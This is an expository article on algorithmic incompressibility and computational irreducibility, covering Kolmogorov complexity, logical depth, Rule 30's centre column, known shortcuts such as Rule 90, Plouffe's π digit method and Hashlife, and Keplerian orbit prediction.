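# Algorithmic incompressibility: when a system can be understood only by running it

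## Short descriptions and long computations

In the strict sense used in the theory of computation, a string of symbols is algorithmically incompressible when no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. Writers on complexity also use the word for a system whose rules are fully known but whose later behaviour nobody can work out faster than by following those rules step by step. The strict sense concerns the length of a description, and the looser one concerns the time needed to get from the description to an answer. A system can have either property without the other, and a forecaster who confuses them will look for the wrong kind of help.

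Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the theory of description length in the 1960s. Physics raises a question similar to the one about computation time. The physicist Stephen Wolfram observed in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) that anyone can in principle simulate a physical system step by step, but that much of theoretical physics consists of finding shorter methods that reach the same outcome.

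### Programs, steps and universal machines

A program is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can carry out. Alan Turing proposed the standard model of such a machine in 1936. At each step, the machine reads one symbol on a tape and looks up that symbol and its current internal state in a fixed table, which specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Computer scientists measure the time of a computation by counting these steps.

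Turing also showed that a single machine, called a universal machine, can do the work of all the others by running any program given to it as input. *Kolmogorov Complexity*, a set of lecture notes by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, states this formally for a universal machine U. For every function f that some program computes, there is a program p such that U(p, y) = f(y) for every input y. An ordinary laptop would be a universal machine if its memory were unlimited.

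Even a single particle moving in a finitely complicated box can perform any computation. Charles Bennett notes in *Complexity in the Universe* that one can choose the particle's starting condition so that it enters a certain region if and only if White has a winning strategy in chess. A general method for forecasting the particle could therefore forecast any computation.

### Rule 30

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update by the same fixed rule, based on each cell's neighbourhood. In the simplest family, the cells form a row, each is white (0) or black (1), and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so the family has 2^8 = 256 rules.

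Rule 30 is the member with the formula

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right).

OR gives 1 when at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one is. Written out in full, the rule is this table:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, 00011110, is the number 30 in binary, hence the name.

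Start with one black cell on an endless white row. That cell has the neighbourhood 010, so it stays black. The white cell on its left has the neighbourhood 001 and the one on its right has 100, and both turn black. The second row is therefore 111. In the third row the middle cell turns white, because its neighbourhood was 111, and so does the cell to its right, whose neighbourhood was 110. The first four rows are:

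```
   1
  111
 11001
1101111
```

Reading straight down the middle gives the centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1.

The left side of the growing triangle shows some regularity, but the centre column looks like a record of coin tosses. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) counted 500,768 black cells and 499,232 white ones in the first million. The number of heads in a million fair coin tosses has a standard deviation of 500, so an excess of 768 over half is not unusual. Every possible block of up to 22 cells appears somewhere in the column, and none of the many statistical tests Wolfram tried found a significant departure from randomness. But the rule involves no chance, so everyone who applies it gets the same column and can check the result against Wolfram Research's *A Million Bits of the Center Column* (2017).

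### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) counts any input the program reads as part of its length, so hiding the string in the input doesn't make the program shorter. Ten thousand 1s in a row have low complexity because the short program "print 1, ten thousand times" produces them. The first n digits of π also have low complexity, because a program of fixed size can generate them once n is specified, which takes about log n more bits.

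The choice of programming language changes the complexity of a string x by at most a constant. A LISP program that translates Java can take the shortest Java program for x as input and produce x. Hence K_LISP(x) ≤ K_Java(x) + c, where c is the length of the translator, and a translator in the other direction gives the reverse inequality. Neither translator depends on x. If each takes 10,000 bits, the two complexities differ by at most 10,000 bits, whether x has a thousand symbols or a trillion. The theory is about how K grows as strings get longer. For a string of a thousand symbols the bound is useless, and Grünwald and Vitányi accordingly attach little meaning to the exact complexity of any one string.

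Very few strings have short programs, and the proof is a matter of counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits. To shorten one of them by more than k bits is to find it a program of fewer than n − k bits. The number of bit strings that short, whether or not they work as programs, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so programs shorter than n−k bits can print fewer than 2^(n−k) of the 2^n strings of length n, or fewer than one in 2^k. Fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20, however long the strings are. No string has a complexity much above its length, since a program can always contain the string and an instruction to print it.

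No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. A larger program could then use it to go through all strings in order of length, compute K for each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds one million. Such a string exists, by the counting argument. If the larger program takes 10,000 bits, plus 20 for the number one million, then a program of 10,020 bits prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. Starting with a longer program would not avoid this, because one could raise the threshold. The argument is related to the Berry paradox, in which "the least number that nobody can describe in under twenty words" itself describes that number in under twenty words. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem builds on the same idea.

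K is nevertheless well defined. Scott Aaronson makes this point in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, replying to a sceptic who had called it undefinable. Every string has a shortest program, but there is no general procedure for finding its length. Upper bounds are easy to get, because any compression software that shrinks a file and can restore it exactly provides one. A failure to shrink the file, however, shows very little. A lecturer on Complexity Explorer, a site for online courses, warns that a short description may still exist, and gives the example of Rule 30, whose pattern has one but is very hard to compress with standard algorithms.

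### Two strings of a million symbols

Somebody tosses a fair coin a million times and lists the results as bits. By the counting argument, the chance that any program shorter than 999,980 bits outputs this list is less than one in a million, so for practical purposes the only description of the list is the list itself.

A full description of the first million cells of Rule 30's centre column consists of the eight-bit table, the starting row, an instruction to keep the middle cell, and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits because 2^20 is 1,048,576. The exact total depends on the language. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, reports a 74.5-bit program for the first 500 cells, written in the same code as every other sequence in the study. Extending it to a million cells should add at most another 20 bits or so. The total would then be about 100 bits, or one bit for every 10,000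 cells.

Computing the cells from that description takes a lot of work. After t steps the triangle is 2t + 1 cells wide, so running the rule for n steps takes about n² updates. A million cells of the column therefore take a trillion updates, or a million for each cell kept. Skipping the cells that are too far to the side to affect the centre in time halves the work, but it still grows as n². A current computer updates many cells with one instruction and can easily do a trillion updates, but a billion cells of the column would take a million times as many. Wolfram does not doubt that some method is faster than n², and would count finding one as a partial result. He offers a prize for answering whether a drastically faster method exists, as one of several questions, and Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about the problem, still listed it as open in October 2026.

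| A million symbols | Shortest known description | Work to print them |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | A few dozen bits | About a million steps |
| Fair coin tosses | About a million bits | About a million steps, by copying the list |
| Rule 30's centre column | About a hundred bits | About a trillion cell updates, by direct running |

The coin tosses are incompressible in length. Rule 30's column is compressible in length but may be incompressible in time, though nobody has proved this. The distinction makes a large practical difference to forecasting, because someone predicting the coin tosses lacks information that no computer can supply, while someone predicting Rule 30 has all the information and lacks only computing time.

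Many real sequences can be only partly compressed. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten still produces an unpredictable list, but the bias makes the list shorter to describe. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the complexity of n tosses is about n times the entropy of the coin, which here is 0.47 bits per toss. A million tosses then need about 470,000 bits, roughly half the length of the full list. When a deterministic system produces the list, knowing its rule can remove nearly all of the description.

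Someone who sees the column without being told the rule is worse off than either forecaster, because they must first find the short description. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin gave a universal method that tries all programs and allots more time to shorter ones. It finds any given program p within a constant multiple of 2^|p| × t(p) steps, where |p| is the program's length and t(p) its running time. For a program of 74.5 bits, 2^|p| alone is about 2.7 × 10^22. Silva's search system avoids some of this computation by inferring part of a program's structure from the data, but it misses programs outside its reach. It recovered programs for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, including Rule 30, although many of the sequences coincide and the successes cover only 606 of 2,095 distinct ones. Silva accepted a program only if it was shorter than the data it accounted for and also predicted terms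 not used in the search, which is a sensible test for any claim to have found the rule behind a series.

### Logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Bennett proposed a measure that accounts for it, called logical depth, which is the time a near-shortest program needs to print a string. He argued in a blog post, *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), that the shortest program for an object represents its most plausible explanation, so the program's running time represents the number of steps in the object's most plausible history.

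The word "near-shortest" matters, because a program a few bits longer than the shortest might run enormously faster, and it would be odd to ignore it. Bennett therefore brings in all the programs for x and weights them by length. Feed a universal machine a random program, with a coin toss for each bit. Let P(x) be the probability that it prints x and stops, and P_t(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence when

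P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^(−b).

Each additional bit of length halves a program's weight, so short programs contribute most of P(x). With b = 20, programs that finish within t steps must make up less than a millionth of the total weight. In the 2012 post's version, which uses length, a string is deep when every program that prints it quickly can itself be compressed by many bits.

Under this definition, a list of coin tosses is shallow because the program that contains the list is fast and about as short as any other that produces it. A million zeros are also shallow, since a tiny loop prints them quickly. For the Rule 30 column, the program that contains the list is fast but roughly a million bits longer than necessary, so its weight is negligible. The weight lies with the short programs, and the known ones are slow. Bennett makes the same observation about the second million digits of π, which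 look random and can be produced by a small, slow program, but by no known small, fast one. He calls them possibly deep and adds that nobody has proved it. The Rule 30 column is also possibly deep, but this has not been proved either.

Depth is also different from age. An old rock's isotope ratios record how long ago it solidified, but the rock is shallow if a computer could simulate its ageing quickly. Bennett says its history was long and rather uneventful. A fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution.

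Depth is a rather coarse measure for Rule 30. Its value carries over from one universal machine to another only to within a polynomial. In Bennett's illustration, one machine may need t² + 4t + 23 steps for what another does in t. The gap between direct running, at n² steps, and a very good shortcut, at n, is no bigger than that. Whether a million cells require a trillion steps or only a few million is therefore a well-defined question only for a specified machine.

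### Kauffman's statement

In *At Home in the Universe* (1995), the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman wrote that an algorithm is its own shortest description. In the first chapter of *Investigations* (2000), also available online as KurzweilAI's *Prolegomenon to a General Biology* (2001), he cites a theorem that most programs have no compact description of what they print, and writes that "we must just unleash the program and watch it print what it prints." He concludes from this that no general law can cover every physical system in the class that includes computers.

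The 1995 statement is about length, and it is correct if read as a claim about a program's text. The shortest program for a string is nearly incompressible. If a much shorter program could print its text, adding an instruction to run that text would give a shorter program for the original string, which is impossible. By the counting argument, most long program texts chosen at random have no shorter description either. But a program's output is a different string from its text, and whenever the output is much longer, the program is a compact description of it. Rule 30 meets Kauffman's definition of a law, which is a compact description, available ahead of time, of what the program will print.

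Kauffman's statement can support the claim that a system has no shorter description, but it does not follow that the system has to be run. That second claim is about time, so it needs a further argument about the number of steps. For example, a program that contains the results of a million coin tosses and an instruction to print them almost certainly has no description that is much shorter. Yet anyone who wants to know the 700,000th symbol can look it up in the program's text without running anything. Rule 30, by contrast, fits in eight bits, and the case for having to run it rests entirely on the fact that nobody has found a much faster method.

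### The forecaster's order of work

A forecaster who lacks information about the rule or the starting state first needs measurements or probabilities. If the forecaster knows both and is short only of time, it makes sense to start with the methods that need the least computation.

1. **State the question.** The colour of the millionth centre cell and the share of black among the first million cells are both questions about the same run of Rule 30, and only the latter leaves room for a small error.
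2. **Look for a formula**, or for any other shortcut, meaning a method that finds the later state with far less work than running every step.
3. **Approximate.** This works where an answer can be nearly right and where small errors stay small. The colour of a single cell is either right or wrong.
4. **Summarise.** Replace the detailed state by a few totals or averages, and look for a rule that those follow. "About half black" has held for the first billion cells of the centre column, although nobody has proved that it always will.
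5. **Ask for a proof of hardness.** Decades of failure to find a shortcut are evidence that none exists. A proof would be a reason to stop looking, and for Rule 30's centre column there is none yet.
6. **Otherwise, run the system.** With an exact rule and an exact starting state this gives the right answer, provided that the computer finishes before the forecast is due.

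## What counts as a shortcut, and how to look for one

A shortcut could let someone skip steps of a computation or finish it faster. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) describes the question in Wolfram's 1985 paper as whether someone who can calculate a physical system's behaviour by simulating every step can always go directly to the nth step instead. Wolfram conjectured that in most cases they cannot. The version in his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002) concerns speed. As Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) summarise it in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, another system can do some computations faster, but simulating most non-trivial ones takes roughly as many steps as the original. They add that Wolfram does not seem to say whether such systems have no shortcut or merely no known one, and they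 prefer the second, weaker reading.

In the 2002 sense, a system is computationally irreducible if it has no shortcut, that is, no method that finds its later states with much less work than running it.

### Speed and path

A method can skip intermediate states without being faster, so the absence of a faster method does not mean that every method must pass through those states. Take 10!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Multiplying in order takes nine multiplications and passes through 2!, 3! and so on up to 9!. Multiplying 1 to 5 (120), then 6 to 10 (30,240), and then the two results also takes nine multiplications, but 6!, 7!, 8! and 9! never appear. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) uses factorials to make this point and contrasts them with powers of 3, where skipping values does save work. Repeated squaring reaches 3^1000 in 14 multiplications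 instead of 999.

A literal ban on avoiding the intermediate states would be too strict. Suppose a program runs Rule 30 with black and white swapped throughout and swaps them back at the end. It never produces the true intermediate rows, yet nobody would call it a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore allow for methods that follow nearly the same path. Their definition has three parts:

1. A simulator is a machine that, given n, writes out rows 1 to n of the automaton in order. It is efficient if no other simulator beats it by more than a constant factor. For Rule 30 an efficient simulator takes about n² steps.
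2. An approximation of a simulator is a machine that, on the way to its answer, writes down data r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, in order, such that one fixed program P can quickly turn each rᵢ into row i. "Quickly" means in little time compared with the simulator's average time per row.
3. The automaton is irreducible if every machine that gives the correct row for every n is an approximation of a simulator.

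Zwirn and Delahaye prove that if an automaton is irreducible in this sense, no machine that gives every row is faster than an efficient simulator by more than a constant factor. They take any such machine and pause it each time some rᵢ appears, so that P can write out row i. This makes the machine a simulator, so it cannot beat the efficient one. The pauses add almost nothing to the total time, so the original machine cannot beat the efficient simulator either.

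The 2011 wording has a technical fault because it limits P to a vanishing fraction of the average time per row. For Rule 30 that means less than order n, which is too little time even to write down the 2n + 1 cells of row n. Zwirn's 2013 version instead allows P the same order of time as the average. It also covers systems that are hard only some of the time. If every second value of a function is 1 and the others are irreducible, the function still counts as irreducible, though not "strongly" so.

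The theorem shows that if every way of computing a system's later state must go through its earlier states, then none is faster than running the system. It does not show that any such system exists. Zwirn and Delahaye left that open and listed candidates, including Rule 30, Rule 110, n!, the decimal digits of 2^n and the nth prime. Zwirn's later remarks count against n! and the digits of 2^n. The nth prime is doubtful too, because mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century how to count the primes below a number without listing them all.

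### What does not count

A faster computer is not a shortcut, because it carries out the same steps. The work of running Rule 30 for n steps grows as n², so a machine a thousand times faster gets only about 32 times further down the centre column in the same time.

A rule that does several steps at once is not a shortcut either. Thirty neighbouring cells of a Rule 30 row determine the middle ten cells of the row ten steps later. Someone could work out all 2^30 cases (about a billion) beforehand, then advance the pattern in blocks of ten cells by ten steps. The millionth centre cell would then take about ten billion look-ups instead of a trillion updates, but the work would still grow as n². Zwirn and Delahaye cite a general theorem, called linear speed-up, by which any computation can be sped up in this way by any fixed factor, apart from the time needed to read the input. This is why the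 definitions ignore constant factors.

Letting the blocks grow slowly with n does a little better, so that the number of look-ups on an ordinary computer grows only as n²/(log n)². Wolfram expects savings below n² for a related reason: only a tiny fraction of the conceivable square patches of black and white cells can occur in a Rule 30 pattern.

A stored table of answers doesn't count either. For any single question with a fixed answer, the fastest program just prints the stored answer. But somebody had to run the system to fill the table, and the table is useless beyond its last entry. The formal definitions exclude stored answers by requiring one program that works for every n. A forecaster can apply the same standard by counting the work of preparing a method as part of the work of using it.

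### Time, memory and processors

A computation can be measured by its memory use and running time as well as its total number of steps. Running Rule 30 for a million steps takes about a trillion updates, but the computer needs to keep only the current row, which is at most two million bits, or a quarter of a megabyte. If every cell had its own processor, the run would take a million rounds. The total work would be the same, but the answer would arrive sooner, and a forecaster with a deadline may care only about that.

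A method can save one of these resources by using more of another. The table of blocks above saves time by using a great deal of memory, while the digits of π, discussed below, can be computed in a way that saves memory but takes more time. A claim that a system has or lacks a shortcut is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which resource the shortcut would save.

### One system, several questions

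The verdict also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Nobody can write out row n of a growing pattern in fewer than about n steps, since the row is that long. A single cell might need only about log n steps, which is the time it takes to read the digits of n. Zwirn and Delahaye compared the cost of running various rules from one black cell with the cost of writing row n directly:

| Rule | What grows from one black cell | Running to row n | Writing row n directly |
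|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One black cell that stays put | Order n | Constant |
| 2 | One black cell that moves sideways | Order n | Order n |
| 158 | A regular striped triangle | Order n² | Order n |
| 90 | Nested triangles | Order n² | Order n |
| 30 and 110 | An irregular pattern | Order n² | No fast method known |

Rule 158 shows how simple a shortcut can be. Its even-numbered rows are 1110 repeated across the full width and cut off after a final 1, so you can write row 1,000 without seeing row 999.

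Some cells of a pattern can be harder to predict than others. In Rule 150, which makes each new cell the XOR of all three old ones, the centre column is always black, so predicting it takes no work. Predicting the column next to it takes a short calculation, for which Wolfram gives a formula. Counting the starting row as the first, the nth cell is black if n written in binary ends in an odd number of zeros. The number 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary, which ends in three zeros, so the thousandth cell is black.

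Averages can be easier still. If the starting row of Rule 30 consists of fair coin tosses, we can show without simulation that every later cell is black with probability exactly one half. A cell at step t depends on 2t + 1 starting cells. Each new cell is its left neighbour XOR a value that depends only on the other two cells, so the leftmost of those starting cells affects the result only through a chain of XORs. Flipping that one coin therefore always flips the result, which makes black and white equally likely. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states this as a theorem. Its proof relies on a lemma that is false as worded, because it covers values that depend on the fair bit (any bit XOR itself is 0), but the argument above avoids this problem. The argument doesn't apply to the pattern that grows from a single black cell, because that starting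 row isn't random.

### Rule 90: leaping by powers of two

In Rule 90, each new cell is the XOR of its left and right neighbours. Over two steps, the middle cell's contributions cancel, so each new cell is the XOR of the cells two places to its left and right. In general, the row 2^j steps later can be computed at once by taking the XOR of the cells 2^j places to either side. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six of these computations replace 1,000 steps for any starting row.

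When Rule 90 starts from one black cell, there is a quicker way to find the color of any given cell. Each entry in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it. Rule 90 does the same addition but keeps only whether the result is odd or even, which is what XOR does. Every other cell in a row is always white. If we skip those and number the rest of row t from the left edge as k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, cell k is black exactly when the binomial coefficient C(t, k) is odd.

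Édouard Lucas proved a theorem in 1878 that settles this from the binary digits of t and k. C(t, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in k has a 1 above it in t. For t = 1,000:

```
1000 = 1111101000
   8 = 0000001000
   4 = 0000000100
```

In binary, 8 has a single 1, and 1000 also has a 1 in that position, so C(1000, 8) is odd and that cell is black. C(1000, 4) is even, and its cell white, because 1000 has a 0 where 4 has its 1. Checking a cell this way takes ten digit comparisons instead of about a million cell updates, and a cell at step one trillion would take forty comparisons.

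The theorem works for the same reason as the leaps. C(t, k) is the coefficient of x^k in (1 + x)^t. Squaring 1 + x gives 1 + 2x + x², and the middle term drops out modulo 2 because its coefficient is even. Repeated squaring therefore gives (1 + x)^8 = 1 + x^8 modulo 2, and likewise for every other power of two. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, (1 + x)^1000 is the product of six such factors modulo 2, and it contains x^k only if k is a sum of some of those six numbers.

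This suggests first testing any other rule by writing two steps as a single formula and checking whether it is as short as the formula for one step, as it is for Rule 90.

### The digits of π: less memory, no less time

Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that finding the nth digit of π required finding all the earlier ones. Simon Plouffe discovered in 1995 that it does not. The method works in base 16 and uses the series

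π = Σ 16^(−k) × [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)], for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Multiplying π by 16^n moves the wanted digit to just after the point, and we can discard everything before the point. In the part with denominator 8k + 1, only the remainder of 4 × 16^(n−k) on division by 8k + 1 matters. Repeated squaring finds this remainder in about log n multiplications, and the numbers never get much larger than the denominator. The other three parts work the same way. Terms beyond k = n shrink so fast that a few of them are enough.

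The older methods need all n digits of π, so their memory use grows with n, while Plouffe's method needs only a few short numbers. But it still has to add about n terms, so its running time grows at least as fast as n, and no known method takes less. (Wolfram attributes the running time to n-digit precision, but the method works at ordinary precision, and the time comes from the number of terms.) Plouffe's method therefore avoids the intermediate results without reducing the time below order n. Finding the quadrillionth digit this way would save memory but still take quadrillions of operations.

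### Hashlife: leaping when patterns repeat

John Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a square grid. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. In 1984, Bill Gosper published a method, now called Hashlife, that can advance some patterns trillions of steps within seconds.

Hashlife relies on the fact that influence spreads by at most one cell per step. An 8-by-8 square therefore determines its central 4-by-4 square two steps later. Hashlife computes this result once, stores it, and looks it up whenever the same 8-by-8 square recurs, anywhere on the grid and at any time. For a 16-by-16 square, it takes nine overlapping 8-by-8 squares, moves each forward two steps, joins the results into four new 8-by-8 squares, and moves those forward two more. This gives the central 8-by-8 square four steps later.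 Doubling the side of the square doubles the number of steps Hashlife can skip, so a 1,024-by-1,024 square gives its centre 256 steps later.

If the pattern contains few distinct squares, each doubling takes about the same small amount of work, and forty doublings cover a trillion steps. A pattern that sends out a regular stream of identical objects is ideal. In a disordered pattern, nearly every square is new, so the table fills the memory and Hashlife may run more slowly than direct simulation. The rules of Life are the same in both cases, so whether there is a shortcut depends on the starting pattern. Hashlife builds its table during the run instead of starting with a ready-made table of answers, so its running time includes the work of building it.

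Repetition in time can also provide a shortcut, but it may take too long to appear. On a ring of N cells, Rule 30 has only 2^N possible states, so it must eventually repeat. After that, anyone can find a later state by dividing the number of steps since the cycle began by the period and looking up the state at the remainder. Wolfram found that, starting from one black cell, the period grows roughly as 2^(0.63N) on rings of up to 47 cells. If that growth continues, a ring of 100 cells would take about nine billion billion steps to complete its first cycle.

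### Rule 30's centre column

Rule 30 resists each of these methods. Its formula, with 0 and 1 as numbers and only odd or even mattering, is a + b + c + bc for neighbouring cells a, b and c. Two steps together, on five neighbouring cells a to e, give

a + d + e + bd + be + cd + ce + de + bde + cde.

The expression for two steps has ten terms, compared with four for one step. Wolfram reports that the expressions keep getting more complicated with more steps and show no sign of simplifying. Without the product bc, the rule would be Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory. Hashlife also saves little work, because the irregular part of the pattern rarely repeats anything but short blocks.

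The pattern has exact order near its edges. Each cell on a diagonal parallel to the right edge of the triangle is the previous cell on that diagonal XOR a value that depends only on the two diagonals nearer the edge. If those two repeat every p rows, then after p rows this diagonal has either returned to its starting colour or flipped, so it repeats every p or 2p rows. Every period is therefore a power of two. This is a shortcut for any fixed diagonal, but the periods soon become very long. *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler* gives 4,194,304 rows for the 54th diagonal. The centre cell of row n lies about n diagonals in, so each new row needs a new, longer table of repeating values. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) gives a compact form for looking up a cell on a fixed diagonal in about log n operations, not counting the work of building that form.

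In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the centre column that grows from one black cell:

1. Does it always remain non-periodic?
2. Does each colour occur equally often on average?
3. Does computing the nth cell take at least order n effort?

Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler listed all three as open in October 2026.

Running the rule shows that the column does not become periodic within the first billion steps. Wolfram credits Erica Jen with proving in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. Her proof works from right to left, which is possible because each new cell is left XOR (centre OR right), so one can recover the left cell from the new, centre and right cells. Suppose two neighbouring columns repeat every p rows from row T onward. Then the column to their left must also repeat every p rows, and so must every column further left. But a column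 far enough to the left stays white for more than p rows after row T and then turns black when the growing triangle reaches it, so it cannot repeat every p rows. A similar argument covers columns that are not neighbours, but not a single column, because one column is not enough to reconstruct the rest.

*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column in Rule 30 can settle permanently on one colour, the simplest kind of repetition, if the pattern starts from a finite number of black cells. For a column to stay white for ever, the cells to its left in the starting row would have to alternate without end. If all the black cells start within w places of the centre, the centre can keep its starting colour for at most w + 2 rows. Rule 90 has no such limit, since a white centre that starts with a black cell on either side stays white for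 ever. The next case for Rule 30, a column that ends up alternating between two colours, is still open.

Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones in the first billion. The black count is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average for a fair coin, which is unremarkable.

A pattern that lasts a billion steps may still break later. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then keeps one colour for at least the next million. In a more extreme case from number theory, a standard estimate of how many primes lie below n, the logarithmic integral, is too high for every n anyone has checked, but mathematicians have proved it is too low for some n below 10^317. For Rule 30, the boundary between the ordered left side and the irregular middle moves away from the centre by about a quarter of a cell per step, which makes a late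 return to order look unlikely, but Wolfram knows of no way to exclude it.

The question about effort has a demanding threshold. Wolfram describes a machine that receives the digits of n and answers in far fewer than n steps, though he admits that using n as the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A method that took n^1.5 steps would not win the prize, even though it would cut the work for the millionth cell from a trillion steps to a billion, which a forecaster could reasonably call a shortcut.

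### Searching among small machines

Another way to judge how common shortcuts are is to try to predict the results of many small programs without running them to the end. Zenil and colleagues did this with Turing machines that use two symbols. They ran all 4,096 machines with two internal states and all 2,985,984 with three on the inputs 0 to 20, for at most 1,000 steps per input. When a machine finished on only some inputs, they predicted the missing values using a function in the software Mathematica that guesses a formula from the start of a number sequence. They then ran the machines for longer to check the predictions. A prediction counted as correct only if the outputs, the running times and the amount of tape used all matched.

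After removing mirror-image duplicates, they had 1,684 cases to examine among the three-state machines. In the first round, the predictor was wrong in 45 cases, and in 108 others the longer run produced values it had not predicted. In the second round, they let the predictor focus on the later values of each sequence and ran the machines for two million steps. It made no wrong predictions, but it had no prediction for eight cases, about 0.5%. All eight eventually finished when run directly, the longest after 894,481,409 steps.

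They also drew 56 million four-state machines at random and kept those whose early outputs matched a function already seen in the smaller machines. Of the machines they kept, 30,955 had missing values that looked recoverable. The predictor failed on 69 of these and succeeded on the other 99.8%.

These rates do not show that shortcuts are common among programs in general. Machines this small mostly do simple things, and the four-state sample contained only machines that appeared to compute functions the researchers had already seen. In one failure, the predictor matched sixteen running times in a row and then gave 45,925 instead of 43,739. A simple rule gives the correct value. Starting with the fifth term, every second term is three times the term two places earlier, plus 2, and 3 × 14,579 + 2 = 43,739.

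The eight unpredicted cases are no better as evidence that some machines have no shortcut. One of them gave the outputs 21, 43, 1367, 2735, 1398111, 2796223 and so on. Every second number is twice the one before it plus 1, so the sequence has at least a partial pattern, although the predictor found no formula for the whole. The way the outputs are written also affects whether the predictor succeeds. One machine printed alternating 1s and 0s, which the researchers converted to decimal as 1, 2, 5, 10, 21, 42. The predictor handled that sequence, but the researchers report that the conversion made it miss others.

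### Records that do not compress

If a predictor or compression program fails on the record of a system's past behaviour, that is weak evidence that the system has to be run, partly because every such program looks for a limited range of patterns. Rule 30's centre column passes statistical tests even though it can be described in a hundred bits. Wolfram also found no pattern with families of tests that he generated from cellular automata, or with a neural network that he tried to train to compute the column.

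A more basic reason is that a compression program works only from the record, while a shortcut may use the rule and the number n. Suppose someone encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a modern cipher such as AES and a fixed key. The output looks as random as Rule 30's. It passes the standard tests of randomness, and no compression software will shrink it. Yet anyone who holds the key has a shortcut to the billionth block, because they can compute it with a single encryption and without computing any of the others.

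A compressible record doesn't prove that a shortcut exists either. If one inserts 999 white cells after each cell of Rule 30's centre column, the new record compresses to a small fraction of its length, but predicting the original cells is exactly as hard as before. Wolfram similarly notes that a small statistical bias in the original column would speed up its computation slightly at best.

Proving that a whole class of methods cannot work is more informative. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. One with four states can compute the Rule 150 column described earlier. It reads the binary digits of n from the lowest upward and only has to track whether it has seen an odd or even number of zeros before the first 1. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) compares subsequences of the first 131,072 cells of Rule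 30's centre column and shows that an automaton of this kind would need at least 8,191 states to produce the column. This excludes any formula as simple as Rule 150's, but not a larger automaton or another kind of method.

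## Why Newtonian and relativistic mechanics can often predict ahead

Astronomers can calculate where Mercury will be in a thousand years without tracing every orbit in between. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for Rule 30's centre column, although the rule is far simpler than the law of gravity. Physics also has problems that physicists can solve only by simulation, and some of them arise from the same laws that make Mercury's position easy to calculate.

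### One planet and the Sun

Take a single planet whose mass is negligible next to the Sun's. As it moves, several quantities stay constant, and together they fix its path. One is its energy per unit of mass,

ε = v²/2 − GM/r,

where v is the planet's speed, r its distance from the Sun, M the Sun's mass and G the gravitational constant. If ε is negative, the planet moves on an ellipse whose longest diameter is 2a, with a = −GM/(2ε). Another constant is h, the angular momentum per unit of mass, which is r times the part of the velocity at right angles to the line from the Sun. It gives the eccentricity e through 1 − e² = h²/(GMa). An eccentricity of 0 means a circle, and values near 1 mean a long, thin ellipse. The direction in which the ellipse points is constant too. One measurement of position and velocity therefore determines the whole path, as well as the time for one orbit, 2π√(a³/GM).

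The planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun, so finding its place on the ellipse takes one more equation. Let A be an angle that grows steadily from zero at perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, to a full turn one orbit later. Kepler's equation relates A to another angle, E, which gives the position:

A = E − e sin E (in radians), and r = a(1 − e cos E).

Suppose the orbit takes exactly 88 days, e is 0.2, and we want the planet's position a million days after a perihelion. A million days is 11,363 complete orbits plus 56 days. Each complete orbit returns the planet to perihelion, so only the 56 days matter, and A is 56/88 of a turn, or 229.09 degrees. No elementary formula gives E from A, but Newton's method of successive correction finds it quickly. Starting from 229.09 degrees, it gives 221.43 and then 221.50, and further rounds do not change the second decimal. The planet is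 then 1.15a from the Sun. Predicting the position on day 56 takes the same two rounds, and predicting it a trillion days ahead requires only a longer division beforehand.

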